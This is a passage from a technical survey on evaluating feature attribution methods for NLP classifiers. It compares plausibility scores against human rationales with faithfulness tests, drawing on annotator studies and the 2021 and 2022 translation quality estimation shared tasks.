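| Soft | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer marks generally do better on both hard metrics, such as F1, and soft metrics, such as AUPRC. Their plausibility results support this only in English, where annotators disagree more. In Portuguese, the majority version scores higher on both metrics. The other soft version, which uses a different loss function, had an F1 of only 0.474 in English and 0.322 in Portuguese, so the loss function matters at least as much as the kind of marks. Training on random tokens produced the highest IOU F1 in English (0.557). Each result comes from one random seed, and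 they found no significant differences between hard and soft versions on HateXplain.

Soft training helped more clearly with the labels. In both languages, the soft version's predicted probabilities were closer than the majority version's to the proportions of annotators who chose each label. The training method in the table produced more plausible attributions than a rival method, but the rival did better on faithfulness, as measured by soft versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency. These soft versions alter tokens in proportion to their attention instead of removing them.

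AUPRC accepts continuous scores from the model but still requires a 0 or 1 for each token in the human rationale. AUC extends more naturally to graded marks. Among pairs of tokens with different numbers of marks, it becomes the fraction in which the token with more marks has the higher attribution score. In the example, the attribution orders 19 of the 24 such pairs correctly, for a score of 0.79.

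Averaging marks causes another problem when annotators choose different labels. Muscato and colleagues describe a post against immigration that two annotators labeled as hate speech and one as offensive. Only the annotator who chose "offensive" marked the word "idiot". A soft rationale gives that word a third of the weight, as if it were a weaker reason for the "hate speech" label, even though the annotator marked it as a reason for "offensive".

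### Whether different groups mark different words

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues collected rationales from 744 people in six groups, which combined two age ranges with three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and White). Participants chose their own labels, and the researchers compared rationales only on the 522 texts that all six groups had labeled the same way. Even on these texts, the groups marked different words. Young Black annotators agreed least with the others on sentiment, and White annotators' rationales were on average the most similar to everyone else's.

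The researchers then compared these rationales with attributions for 16 models. On the sentiment data, the attributions agreed better with older annotators than with younger ones in every ethnic group, except for White annotators on SST-2. The average token F1 was 0.29, and the gap between the best- and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054. The groups hardly differed on CoS-E.

Differences between individual annotators could explain part of a gap that size. Each group contributed only one annotation per text, and the highest and lowest of six noisy averages would differ even without a real difference between groups. The 16 models don't independently confirm the gap, because all of them are scored against the same human annotations. In research on labels, *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) concludes that demographic differences explain only part of the disagreement between annotators.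 The six groups' rationales do show that people can agree on a label without agreeing on the reasons, so a plausibility score based on a narrow group of annotators may not hold for other readers.

### Whether imperfect rationales can still rank techniques

Researchers who only want to know which of two techniques is more plausible may not need perfect rationales. If the annotation errors affect all techniques alike, the better one should still come out ahead. For AUC this is provable under one assumption. Let $a$ be the fraction of marked tokens that aren't really evidence, and $b$ the fraction of unmarked tokens that are. If errors are unrelated to the attribution scores, then on average

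$$\text{AUC}_{\text{measured}}=0.5+(1-a-b)\,(\text{AUC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$$

With $a=0.30$ and $b=0.05$, true AUCs of 0.80 and 0.70 become 0.695 and 0.63. The order stays the same, but both move towards chance and the gap narrows, so more texts are needed to tell them apart.

The assumption fails when annotators tend to miss or add the kind of token that one technique favours. In the earlier comparison, the first attribution of the example sentence had an AUC of 0.76, and the other, which ranked only "thin" above the rationale tokens, had 0.86. If the interface leads the annotator to mark only "wonderful", the first attribution's AUC rises to 1.00, while the other's rises only to 0.89 because it ranks "wonderful" second. This reverses the order of the two techniques even though the annotator made no random mistakes.

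Chiang and Lee found such a change in practice. For each instruction, they selected as many top-scored words as annotators had marked on average, then computed kappa between this selection and the marks of whichever of the three annotators agreed with it best.

| Instruction | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words that support the label | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
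| Parts that support the label | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Words whose removal lowers confidence | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| Sample annotations with whole phrases | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients scores clearly higher than the plain gradient under one instruction and clearly lower under another. With 100 sentences, the differences of 0.01 to 0.03 may be noise, but a swing from 0.34 to 0.47 is less likely to be. Occlusion works by removing words, and it reached its best score, tied with one other instruction, when annotators imagined doing the same. Even then, it scored far below the gradient techniques.

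All the gradient techniques beat occlusion and LIME under all seven instructions, so that part of the ranking doesn't depend on the wording. When techniques score as close together as the gradient and integrated gradients, their ranking on a single set of rationales may mainly reflect how the researchers asked for the rationales.

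## What the scores showed in translation quality estimation

When people are asked to mark "the reason for a label", their marks change with the instructions, partly because the request is vague. Annotators have a more definite target in machine translation, since a translation that deserves a low rating usually contains some wrong words.

Fomicheva and colleagues studied quality estimation models, which predict how people would rate a translation. Errors guide people's ratings, and the hypothesis was that they also guide a successful model's predictions. If so, the words with the highest attributions should be the wrong ones. The idea was also practical, since marking errors word by word takes bilingual experts a lot of time.

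### Why the attributions start inside the model

One example is an Estonian sentence that means "Evald cannot believe that Pille is so attached to her". The machine translation had "You" in place of Evald and "Pilate" in place of Pille. Only a comparison with the source sentence reveals that "Pilate" is wrong. The rating was therefore attributed to the vectors at hidden layers, where attention has already mixed in information from the source. Integrated gradients gave high scores to both wrong words and to the two Estonian names.

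As with top-layer attention, a high score for "Pilate" therefore belongs to the vector at that position and not to the word alone.

The study tested integrated gradients, attention weights and the information bottleneck, and included LIME, which can't be applied to hidden layers, for comparison. The information bottleneck adds as much noise as it can to one layer's vectors without spoiling the output, and gives high scores to positions that tolerate little noise. The published results use layer 10 of 12; layers 9 to 11 matched the errors best.

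### Results for three languages

The table covers translations into English with at least one corrected word: 714 from Romanian, 889 from Estonian and 945 from Nepali.

| Method | Romanian AUC | Romanian AP | Estonian AUC | Estonian AP | Nepali AUC | Nepali AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Information bottleneck | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
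| Attention | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| LIME | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Random | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Translation system's word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| Supervised word tagger | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.89 |

The last two rows are benchmarks. One uses the probability that the translation system gave each word, on the theory that improbable words are more likely to be wrong. The other is a transformer of the same size as the quality estimation model, trained on word labels.

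The random row's AP scores of 0.38, 0.41 and 0.70 are a little above the error rates of 0.28, 0.31 and 0.65, as expected in short texts. For example, the formula for chance-level AP gives 0.38 for an 18-word translation with five errors.

In the first version of their paper, from August 2021, Fomicheva and colleagues labelled LIME's scores "Random" in the main results, which cover only poor translations. The published version lists the same numbers under LIME and adds a true random baseline, which for Estonian has an AUC of 0.50 and ranks a wrong word first in 38% of sentences. Attention therefore did better than the first version suggested. For Estonian, its AP is 0.10 above chance instead of 0.01, and it ranks a wrong word first in 52% of sentences, also above chance. For Nepali, the new baseline lowers chance-level AP from 0.75 to 0.70.

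Fomicheva and colleagues say that the gap between the attributions and the supervised tagger is smallest for Romanian, where the quality estimation model is most accurate. (Its ratings have a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings, compared with 0.66 for each of the other two languages.) This is true for AUC, but the AP gap is slightly smaller for Nepali, at 0.08 against 0.09, only because chance is already at 0.70 there and leaves little room. A fairer measure is how much of the distance from chance to the tagger the best attribution covers. On AUC, that is 72% for Romanian, 42% for Estonian and 59% for Nepali, and the figures for AP are within three percentage points of these. Romanian scores highest on both metrics, but Estonian and Nepali differ a good deal despite equally accurate models, and three languages are too few to establish a pattern.

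As a benchmark, the translation system's word probabilities pose a problem for the hypothesis. They contain no information about the quality estimation model, yet for Estonian they agree with the corrected words better than any attribution does. A method can evidently reach an AUC of 0.64 without using the quality estimation model.

They also trained models to predict the proportion of words that translators had to correct, instead of the rating. The paper reports that these models gave worse attributions than the rating models, even though their target comes from the same corrections as the word labels. Its results support this for attention and integrated gradients in Romanian and Nepali, but not in Estonian. There, attention's AUC was 0.69 with the correction model and 0.63 with the rating model, and integrated gradients had 0.66 and 0.64. LIME did better with the correction models in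 all three languages.

### Injected errors and rare words

Nobody knows for certain what a model trained on real ratings relies on, so Fomicheva and colleagues used a toy task where this is easier to judge. They took 12,000 pairs of Spanish sentences and human English translations, 10,000 of them for training, and damaged half of the translations by inserting, deleting or replacing a random word, or swapping two words, at a rate of 0.1. A classifier trained to tell damaged translations from intact ones reached an F1 of 0.97. The injected errors are the only systematic difference between the two groups, so a classifier this accurate must depend on them somehow.

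The attributions fit that expectation. In the later layers, the information bottleneck gave the errors higher scores on average than the other tokens. The source tokens scored very low, probably because a random word in the middle of an English sentence stands out without the Spanish. In the real Estonian data, by contrast, the model seemed to use both sentences. The toy task therefore supports the method for errors that damage the English, but is weaker evidence for fluent mistakes such as "Pilate". It also can't test the method on deletions, since a deleted word leaves no token to score.

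Word rarity may explain some of the agreement on real translations. When the model predicted low quality, the highest-scored words tended to be the rarest ones in the translation system's training data. Translation systems plausibly make more mistakes on rare words, so an attribution that favoured rare words could agree with the corrections better than chance. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that ranks words by rarity, which would show how much of the agreement rarity explains.

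### The Eval4NLP annotations

Corrected words are a rough record of errors, since a translator who fixes one mistake may have to change several words around it. The overview of the 2021 Eval4NLP competition, also by Fomicheva and colleagues, includes an example in which a Romanian sentence was machine-translated as "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". The translator moved the date to the front and wrote that the troops "began pursuing the retreating Austrians". The software that compares the two versions doesn't detect moved words, so it labelled every word of the machine translation as an error.

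For the competition, annotators marked the errors directly. After rating each translation on a slider, they highlighted the words that explained the rating and the source words that caused the errors. In the example, all three annotators highlighted "withdrawal", two highlighted "Austria" and "in", and one highlighted "20" and "August". The majority vote keeps "withdrawal", "Austria" and "in", which is a sensible account of what went wrong.

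The test set had four language pairs: Estonian to English, Romanian to English, Russian to German, and German to Chinese. Three annotators worked on each of the first two pairs and up to four on the others. When the number of annotators was even, the organisers weighted each vote by how well that person agreed with the rest. Direct marking produced shorter rationales than corrections of the same sentences did. Annotators marked 18% of the words in the Estonian-English translations and 13% in the Romanian-English ones, compared with 26% and 22% for corrections.

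Average kappa between annotators ranged from 0.42, for Estonian source sentences, to 0.67, for translations from Romanian. This agreement is moderate to good, and higher than the 0.25 to 0.34 that the overview cites for a detailed scheme in which experts classify every error by type. Annotators couldn't highlight a word missing from a translation, so they marked omissions in the source sentence. This doesn't work when the source has no matching word. Russian has no articles, for instance, so when a German translation is missing one, there is nothing to mark in either sentence.

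### How the entries ranked

Six teams entered, one of them with two systems. The organisers ranked the entries separately on AUC, AP and recall at k, then averaged the three ranks. The table gives results for the words of the Estonian-English translations. The last column shows how well each system's sentence ratings correlate with human ratings.

| Entry | Word labels in training | AUC | AP | Recall at k | Correlation of ratings |
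|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST-Unbabel, supervised | Real | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| CUNI-Prague | Real | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| NICT-Kyoto | Synthetic | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| IST-Unbabel, unsupervised | None | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Gringham | None | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| CLIP-UMD | Synthetic, in one of two parts | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| LIME (baseline) | None | 0.62 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
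| HeyTUDa | None | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Random (baseline) | None | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.25 | −0.03 |

Gringham has a higher AUC than the unsupervised IST-Unbabel system but a lower AP and recall at k. Its scoring method may explain the difference. Gringham matches the words of the translation with those of the source and gives high scores to words without a good match. Estonian has no articles, so a correct "the" may match nothing and end up near the top of the ranking, where mistakes lower AP more than AUC.

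IST-Unbabel finished ahead of Gringham on averaged rank. It came fifth on AUC and fourth on AP and recall at k, for an average of 4.3, while Gringham came fourth on AUC and fifth on the other two, for an average of 4.7. But AP and recall at k both depend mostly on the top of the attribution ranking, so averaging the three ranks in effect counts the top twice. With only AUC and AP, the two entries would have tied.

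AUC and AP rarely ranked two entries in opposite orders. Each language pair has ten entries, including the baselines, which gives 180 comparisons between entries in total. The order differed in 8 of these, and in each case the two entries' AUCs were at most 0.05 apart, so the choice of metric affected the order of close entries but not the broad ranking.

The results for German to Chinese were much worse than for Estonian to English, with an AUC of 0.71 or less for every team except NICT-Kyoto, which had 0.85. Of the explanations the organisers give, the more likely ones seem to be that the teams had no rated German to Chinese translations to train on and that many of the translations were nearly perfect. The organisers also mention low agreement between annotators as a possible factor, but agreement was even lower for Estonian to English, where scores were among the highest.

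### Which attributions worked without word labels

In *IST-Unbabel 2021 Submission for the Explainable Quality Estimation Shared Task*, Treviso, Guerreiro and colleagues (2021) compared nine techniques before choosing one for their unsupervised entry. The next table gives their results on Romanian-English validation data, where the rationale tokens are again corrected words.

| Technique | Translation AUC | Translation AP | Source AUC |
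|---|---|---|---|
| Attention × norm | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Cross-attention | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Attention | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Gradient × attention output | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| Gradient × hidden states | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Rationaliser | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Attention × norm multiplies each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, since a large weight on a very short vector contributes little. Cross-attention uses only the weights between the source and the translation. Leave-one-out is occlusion with a mask token.

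The three attention techniques had an advantage in this comparison because they had more candidates to choose from. The model has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, and the team scored all 384 heads individually against the word labels. The best head had an AUC of 0.79, and many others were near 0.5. The gradient techniques had only about 25 candidates, one per layer, and LIME had one. Averaging over all heads in the best layer gives a fairer comparison with the gradient techniques. That average has an AUC of 0.74, which is still far above integrated gradients and LIME but slightly below the gradient of the attention output.

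The unsupervised entry therefore also used word labels, although the model never trained on them. The final entry averaged attention × norm scores from several models.

In Fomicheva and colleagues' results for Romanian, integrated gradients scored close to attention, but in Treviso and colleagues' results its AUC was 0.13 lower than attention's. The two studies used different models and data, and they may also have reduced each attribution vector to one number differently. Treviso and colleagues divided each vector by its norm and summed the components, which lets positive and negative components cancel.

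The rationaliser in the last row selects tokens and then rates the translation from them. This design gives more reason to consider its selection faithful than there is for attention weights, as Treviso and colleagues acknowledge in their survey of earlier work. Of the nine methods, the rationaliser agreed least with human rationales.

The entry did better in the competition than on the validation data. For translations into English, its AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.88 for Romanian and from 0.76 to 0.82 for Estonian. The sentences were different, so part of the increase could be due to chance. The competition also labeled errors directly instead of inferring them from corrected words, and cleaner labels can raise AUC even if the attributions don't change.

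### What word labels added

The three best entries for Estonian all learned from labels on individual words. IST-Unbabel's two systems differed by 0.10 in AUC and 0.11 in AP. The supervised one outputs the probability that each word is an error, as any word tagger does. These probabilities aren't attributions in the usual sense, since they don't have to be related to the sentence rating, but the metrics score any list of numbers the same way.

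NICT-Kyoto came first in three of the four language pairs without using human word labels for training. In *Error Identification for Machine Translation with Metric Embedding and Attention*, Rubino, Fujita and Marie (2021) describe making synthetic labels by running the source side of existing translated texts through a machine translation system and labelling the words that differed from the human translation. These labels are crude, because a word can differ from the human translation and still be correct. The method produced about 25 million labelled sentences for Estonian and 42 million for Romanian. The model was trained first on these sentences, and then on 7,000 human-rated sentences per language pair.

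An ablation shows how much the scores depended on the first stage. On the Estonian validation set, the full entry had an AUC of 0.90 and an AP of 0.84. A single model trained without the human ratings still had an AUC of 0.88. Without the synthetic data, AUC fell to 0.63 and AP to 0.51. For Romanian, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.57.

The synthetic word labels may not account for the entire difference, because the synthetic data also included sentence scores and the ablation removed both. The model also computes its word scores in a final layer that only word labels can train. If Rubino and colleagues kept this layer in the ablation, it would have stayed at its random starting values, and 0.63 would understate what the attention weights alone could do. That layer also receives each token's vector directly, so the word scores may not reflect the attention that produces the sentence rating.

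Synthetic labels helped some systems more than others. CLIP-UMD averaged LIME scores with those of a model trained on artificially altered translations. For Estonian, Romanian and Russian, it finished below both of the best systems that used no word labels.

It isn't clear whether word labels helped IST-Unbabel on German to Chinese. The organisers' overview reports an AUC of 0.71 and an AP of 0.47 for the supervised system, and 0.68 and 0.50 for the unsupervised one. Treviso and colleagues report almost the same pairs of numbers with the systems reversed, and conclude that the unsupervised system did better overall. The entries were presumably swapped in one of the two papers.

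### Good ratings without good attributions

In the competition, better ratings didn't reliably come with attributions that found more errors, though this might be expected if models rate translations by their errors. Four entries for Romanian had ratings with a correlation of 0.90, but their AUCs were 0.88, 0.73, 0.68 and 0.63. For German to Chinese, CLIP-UMD had the most accurate ratings, with a correlation of 0.50, but its AUC was only 0.63. NICT-Kyoto's ratings had a correlation of 0.29, and its AUC was 0.85.

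The organisers explain this by the different roles that the rating model plays in each approach. Among entries that explain a rating model after training, they do see more accurate ratings going with better attributions, because IST-Unbabel tends to beat HeyTUDa and the LIME baseline on both. Their results support this for Estonian and Russian. But IST-Unbabel also has by far the best attributions for Romanian, where the three sets of ratings are equally accurate, and for German to Chinese, where its ratings are slightly less accurate than the other two. Technique seems to matter more than the accuracy of the model. HeyTUDa, for example, took gradients at the embedding layer instead of a hidden layer.

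The strangest result was the LIME baseline's AUC of 0.40 for Russian to German, which is well below chance. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.50 with people's, so the model had learned something about quality. The same baseline had an AUC of 0.62 for Estonian, so a simple sign error is unlikely.

### The 2022 rules

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) took over the task in 2022, as part of the competition described in *Findings of the WMT 2022 Shared Task on Quality Estimation* (Zerva, Blain and colleagues, 2022). The rules of WMT's *Task 2* changed two things that had complicated the 2021 results. They made recall at k the primary metric and AUC and AP secondary, so the ranking no longer depended on averaging three metrics. They also barred teams from training on real or synthetic word labels to predict errors. The accuracy of the sentence ratings didn't count towards the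 ranking.

The 2021 results give some idea of what scores well under these rules. The next table lists recall at k on the translations for that year's entries that were trained without word labels.

| Entry | Estonian–English | Romanian–English | Russian–German | German–Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IST-Unbabel, unsupervised | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| Gringham | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
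| LIME (baseline) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| HeyTUDa | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Random (baseline) | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

NICT-Kyoto, the overall winner in 2021, would have had to leave out its synthetic word labels. IST-Unbabel's unsupervised system would have come first in all four language pairs, including Russian to German, where it had tied with Gringham under the old rule. LIME and HeyTUDa would have scored barely above chance at best on the two pairs without rated training data.

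The ban on training with word labels doesn't mention the choice of layers or attention heads, so a team could still have used those labels to pick the best head.

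## Does agreement with people show what the model relied on?

In the translation competition, the word scores that best matched the marked errors came from systems that had learned from word labels, and those scores could be unrelated to the sentence ratings they accompanied. So even if a classifier labels the example sentence positive, and both the attribution and the annotator pick out "acting", "truly" and "wonderful", the classifier may not have relied on the same reasons as the annotator.

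Agreement with human rationales shows what the model relied on only under three assumptions: that the attribution reflects what the output depended on, that the human rationale matches what people base the label on, and that a classifier which uses the same tokens as people also uses them in the same way. The second assumption is doubtful because annotators' marks change with the instructions and the interface. The other two can fail even when annotators mark everything correctly.

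### High scores that owe nothing to the classifier

Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that shows users a heat map with each prediction. The system highlights random content words when the prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system than without it, because they would trust the predictions that came with sensible highlights. But the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

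Jacovi and Goldberg use the example to argue against judging faithfulness by how well users perform. The same heat map would also do well on the overlap metrics. Suppose the five content words in the example sentence ("plot", "thin", "acting", "truly" and "wonderful") get random positive scores and all other words get zero. Each rationale token then outranks the five function words and has an even chance of outranking each of "plot" and "thin", so the expected AUC is 6/7, or 0.86. The expected average precision is 0.73. The invented attribution from the earlier calculations had an AUC of 0.76 and an average precision of 0.67.

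A tagger that learns from human rationales can score even higher. DeYoung and colleagues built one baseline from two models that share no parameters. An extractor learns to find the sentences people marked, and a classifier predicts the label from the extracted text. On FEVER, where the task is to check claims against sources, the extractor had a token F1 of 0.81. It would have had the same F1 with a different classifier or with none. With enough annotated texts and consistent annotators, such a tagger could score close to 1.

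Some agreement exists even before a model has learned its task. Atanasova and colleagues computed attributions for trained models and for copies with random weights. For an LSTM on film reviews, the norm of the gradient had a mean average precision of 0.108 in the trained model and 0.106 in the untrained copies, compared with 0.079 for random scores. On e-SNLI, the corresponding figures were 0.502, 0.410 and 0.297. The LSTM normally starts from pretrained word vectors, and if the untrained copies kept them, that could explain why some words already stood out. For BERT on e-SNLI, the untrained copies scored 0.26 and the trained ones 0.62, so there the agreement came from training. An attribution that changes with training must depend on the model, but it may not accurately show what the output depended on.

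### The same words, used differently

Suppose a classifier adds up one weight per word and labels a text negative if the total is below zero. "Not" has a weight of −1.5, "good" has +1.0, and most other words have zero. The sentence "The acting is not good" totals −0.5, so the classifier correctly labels it negative. An annotator marks "not good". If we rank the words by the absolute value of their weights, those two come first, so AUC is 1.00. The attribution is also faithful, because the classifier uses only these weights.

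Yet the classifier treats "not" as a negative word whatever follows it, whereas a person takes it to reverse "good". If "bad" has a weight of −1.0, then "not bad" gets −2.5, which is more negative than "not good". The AUC of the first sentence doesn't reveal this difference. Ranking by signed scores would help here, since "good" counts against the negative label and drops to the bottom, which lowers AUC to 0.50.

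A cruder classifier could have no weight for "not". It would label the sentence positive, and its attribution would rank "good" first, with the other four words tied at zero. The AUC against the rationale "not good" would still be 0.75.

An attribution gives each token a single number, so it can't show that one token changes the effect of another. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a "linearity assumption" behind heat maps, that some parts of the input matter more than others and each part contributes independently, though they don't necessarily endorse it. To find out how a classifier uses "good", one has to change the words around it and compare the outputs.

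### Faithful attributions that people would reject

A classifier could also rely only on the word "but". This might work fairly well if writers of positive reviews in the training data tended to admit a fault before praising the film. A truthful attribution for this classifier gives "but" a score of 1 and every other word zero. In the example sentence, each rationale token scores below "but" and ties with the other six non-rationale tokens, so AUC is 3/7, or 0.43. If the software breaks ties at random, recall at 3 averages 0.22, compared with 0.30 for a random ranking.

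On a single short text, these values are too close to chance to distinguish the technique from a useless one. Someone comparing techniques by plausibility would therefore discard the one that revealed the classifier's shortcut.

The next table combines two classifiers with two attributions of the example sentence.

| Classifier relies on | Attribution has on top | Plausible | Faithful | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
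| acting, truly, wonderful | acting, truly, wonderful | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |
| but | acting, truly, wonderful | Yes | No | 1.00 |
| but | but | No | Yes | 0.43 |
| acting, truly, wonderful | but | No | No | 0.43 |

AUC, average precision and recall at k are computed only from the attribution and the human rationale. Two rows with the same attribution and rationale therefore get the same scores, even if different classifiers produced the labels.

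### Why people can't judge faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgment should not be used to test faithfulness. Anyone who could tell whether an attribution was right would already understand the model and wouldn't need the attribution. For the same reason, nobody can collect a set of correct attributions to compare against. Scores based on which attributions people approve of, or which parts of the input they mark, measure plausibility.

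They also apply the rule to correct labels. An explanation should account for a model's mistakes as well as its successes, and using the correct answers biases the evaluation towards what the model should have done. This conflicts with the advice for plausibility scores, which is to explain the correct label so that the scores stay comparable with the annotators' marks. When the classifier is wrong, the two tests need attributions for different outputs.

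The argument is convincing when nobody knows what the classifier relies on, but agreement can still be evidence of faithfulness, depending on the alternatives. Suppose that in 80% of texts a good sentiment classifier relies on the words people mark, so a faithful attribution agrees closely with human rationales in about that share of texts. If the only alternative is a random ranking, which agrees that closely in perhaps 5% of texts, close agreement on one text favours the faithful attribution by 16 to 1. If the alternative is a technique that highlights opinion words whatever the classifier does, close agreement slightly favours that unfaithful technique, because it agrees closely on almost every text. High scores can therefore rule out random rankings, but not attributions that resemble human rationales for some other reason.

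### Removing tokens and watching the output

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency get around the problem by going back to the classifier. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that it gives its predicted label for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=p(x)-p(x\setminus r)\qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency}=p(x)-p(r)$$

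where $x\setminus r$ is the text without those tokens and $p(r)$ is the probability when only those tokens remain. A faithful attribution should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

Suppose both classifiers in the table give "positive" a probability of 0.95 when the words they rely on are present, and 0.50 otherwise. The attribution that ranks "acting", "truly" and "wonderful" highest has an AUC of 1.00 for both classifiers, but its comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ. For the classifier that relies on these words, removing them lowers the probability to 0.50 and keeping only them leaves it at 0.95, so comprehensiveness is 0.45 and sufficiency is 0. For the classifier that relies on "but", comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 0.45.

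Researchers still have to decide how many tokens to remove. DeYoung and colleagues used the average length of the human rationales in each dataset, so their test still depends on the human annotations, though only through their length. They also averaged the results of removing the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, and used this average to compare techniques. Their e-SNLI texts average 16 tokens, and in a text of that length the top 1% and the top 5% are both less than one token.

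The best-known objection is that removing tokens creates text unlike the classifier's training data. Without its rationale tokens, the example reads "The plot is thin but the is". If the probability falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the broken sentence. Zaman and Belinkov consider this the main drawback of such tests, and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) repeats the warning for sufficiency.

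Zaman and Belinkov's own results on XNLI, a multilingual set of sentence pairs, suggest that the problem is serious. Thirteen versions of eight techniques, all explaining the top label's score, had comprehensiveness values between 0.278 and 0.316. The norm of each token's embedding, which doesn't depend on the prediction, had 0.311. Since this norm ranks near the top, the test can hardly distinguish faithful attributions from unfaithful ones.

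One reply is to train the model on masked texts before the test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effects of a chosen set of interventions within a stated tolerance, and if those interventions are valid for the model. Masking counts as valid only if the model was trained on masked texts. Standard classifiers usually don't meet this condition. BERT is pretrained on masked text, but with only about 15% of tokens selected for prediction, far fewer than a sufficiency test removes.

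Another objection is that evidence can appear twice, which would be a problem even if every shortened text were natural. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, describe a model that works like a logical OR, so either of two cues is enough for the label, as with the comment containing two personal insults. Comprehensiveness can then be near zero for each cue alone, even if it is large for the pair.

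Some researchers retrain the model on texts without the tokens the attribution ranks highest, which avoids the problem of unnatural inputs. But as Zhou and colleagues point out, the retrained model may reach the same accuracy by using other words. The attribution would then fail the test even though it was right about the original model.

A smaller weakness is that removing a set of tokens ignores differences in score within the set. *Noiser* (2025) therefore uses soft versions of both measures, which randomly mask parts of each token's vector in proportion to its score. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for language models, still describes the original versions as widely adopted.

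### Whether the same techniques win on both

If plausible techniques also tended to be faithful, a plausibility score could be an easy substitute for a faithfulness test. Three studies from 2019 to 2022 measured both properties for the same techniques. The table shows results from DeYoung and colleagues for three of their seven datasets, with plausibility measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC).

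| Ranking | Movies AUPRC | Movies comprehensiveness | CoS-E AUPRC | CoS-E comprehensiveness | e-SNLI AUPRC | e-SNLI comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.606 | 0.080 | 0.395 | 0.105 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.585 | 0.124 | 0.416 | 0.180 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.544 | 0.223 | 0.513 | 0.437 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.594 | 0.072 | 0.357 | 0.081 |

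On Movies, the three techniques rank in opposite orders on agreement with people and on comprehensiveness. On CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions, LIME agreed with people less than random scores did but had three times their comprehensiveness. On e-SNLI and FEVER, however, LIME led on both measures. Part of its lead in comprehensiveness may come from an advantage in how it works, because it derives its scores from the effect of removing words, which is also what comprehensiveness measures.

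Atanasova and colleagues tested faithfulness by masking the top 10% of tokens, then the top 20%, and so on up to 100%, and measuring the classifier's performance each time. They report the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better because performance should fall quickly if the most important tokens are masked first. The next table gives their results for BERT on e-SNLI.

| Technique | Mean average precision | Area after masking (lower is better) |
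|---|---|---|
| Input times gradient, norm | 0.624 | 37.05 |
| Saliency, norm | 0.615 | 38.01 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.24 |
| Shapley value sampling | 0.511 | 56.05 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.14 |
| Input times gradient, mean | 0.356 | 56.98 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 | 53.43 |
| Random | 0.297 | 56.05 |

Here the same technique scored highest on both plausibility and faithfulness. Two other versions, saliency with the mean and guided backpropagation with the norm, scored almost the same as saliency with the norm. Across all nine versions, the rank correlation between plausibility and faithfulness is 0.76. This is weak support for using one as a substitute for the other, because the correlation comes entirely from the four gradient versions that score highest on both, and these are close to being one technique. Among the remaining five, the correlation is −0.10.

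Occlusion shows what can go wrong. Its mean average precision was far above chance, but masking its top tokens hurt the classifier hardly more than masking random ones. This is surprising for a technique that works by removing tokens. Redundant evidence is one possible reason, since occlusion removes one token at a time and gives a low score to any word whose role another word can fill. (Shapley value sampling seems to have the same problem, but its figure matches the random one down to the standard deviation, so one of them may be a copying error.)

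The study covered three datasets and three kinds of model. In three of the nine combinations, the same technique scored best on both plausibility and faithfulness, and it was always input times gradient with the norm. In most of the other six, the most plausible and the most faithful techniques were different versions of gradient techniques with very similar scores.

Plausibility is a worse substitute for faithfulness on film reviews. With BERT, input times gradient had a mean average precision of 0.193, more than twice the 0.079 of random scores, but its area was 50.2, compared with 49.3 for random masking. The area varied by about 9 points between training runs, so noise could hide a moderate effect. Still, nobody could have guessed from the plausibility score that a technique that did so well on e-SNLI would show no measurable faithfulness here. These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's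 argument for reporting faithfulness as a matter of degree, separately for each model and task.

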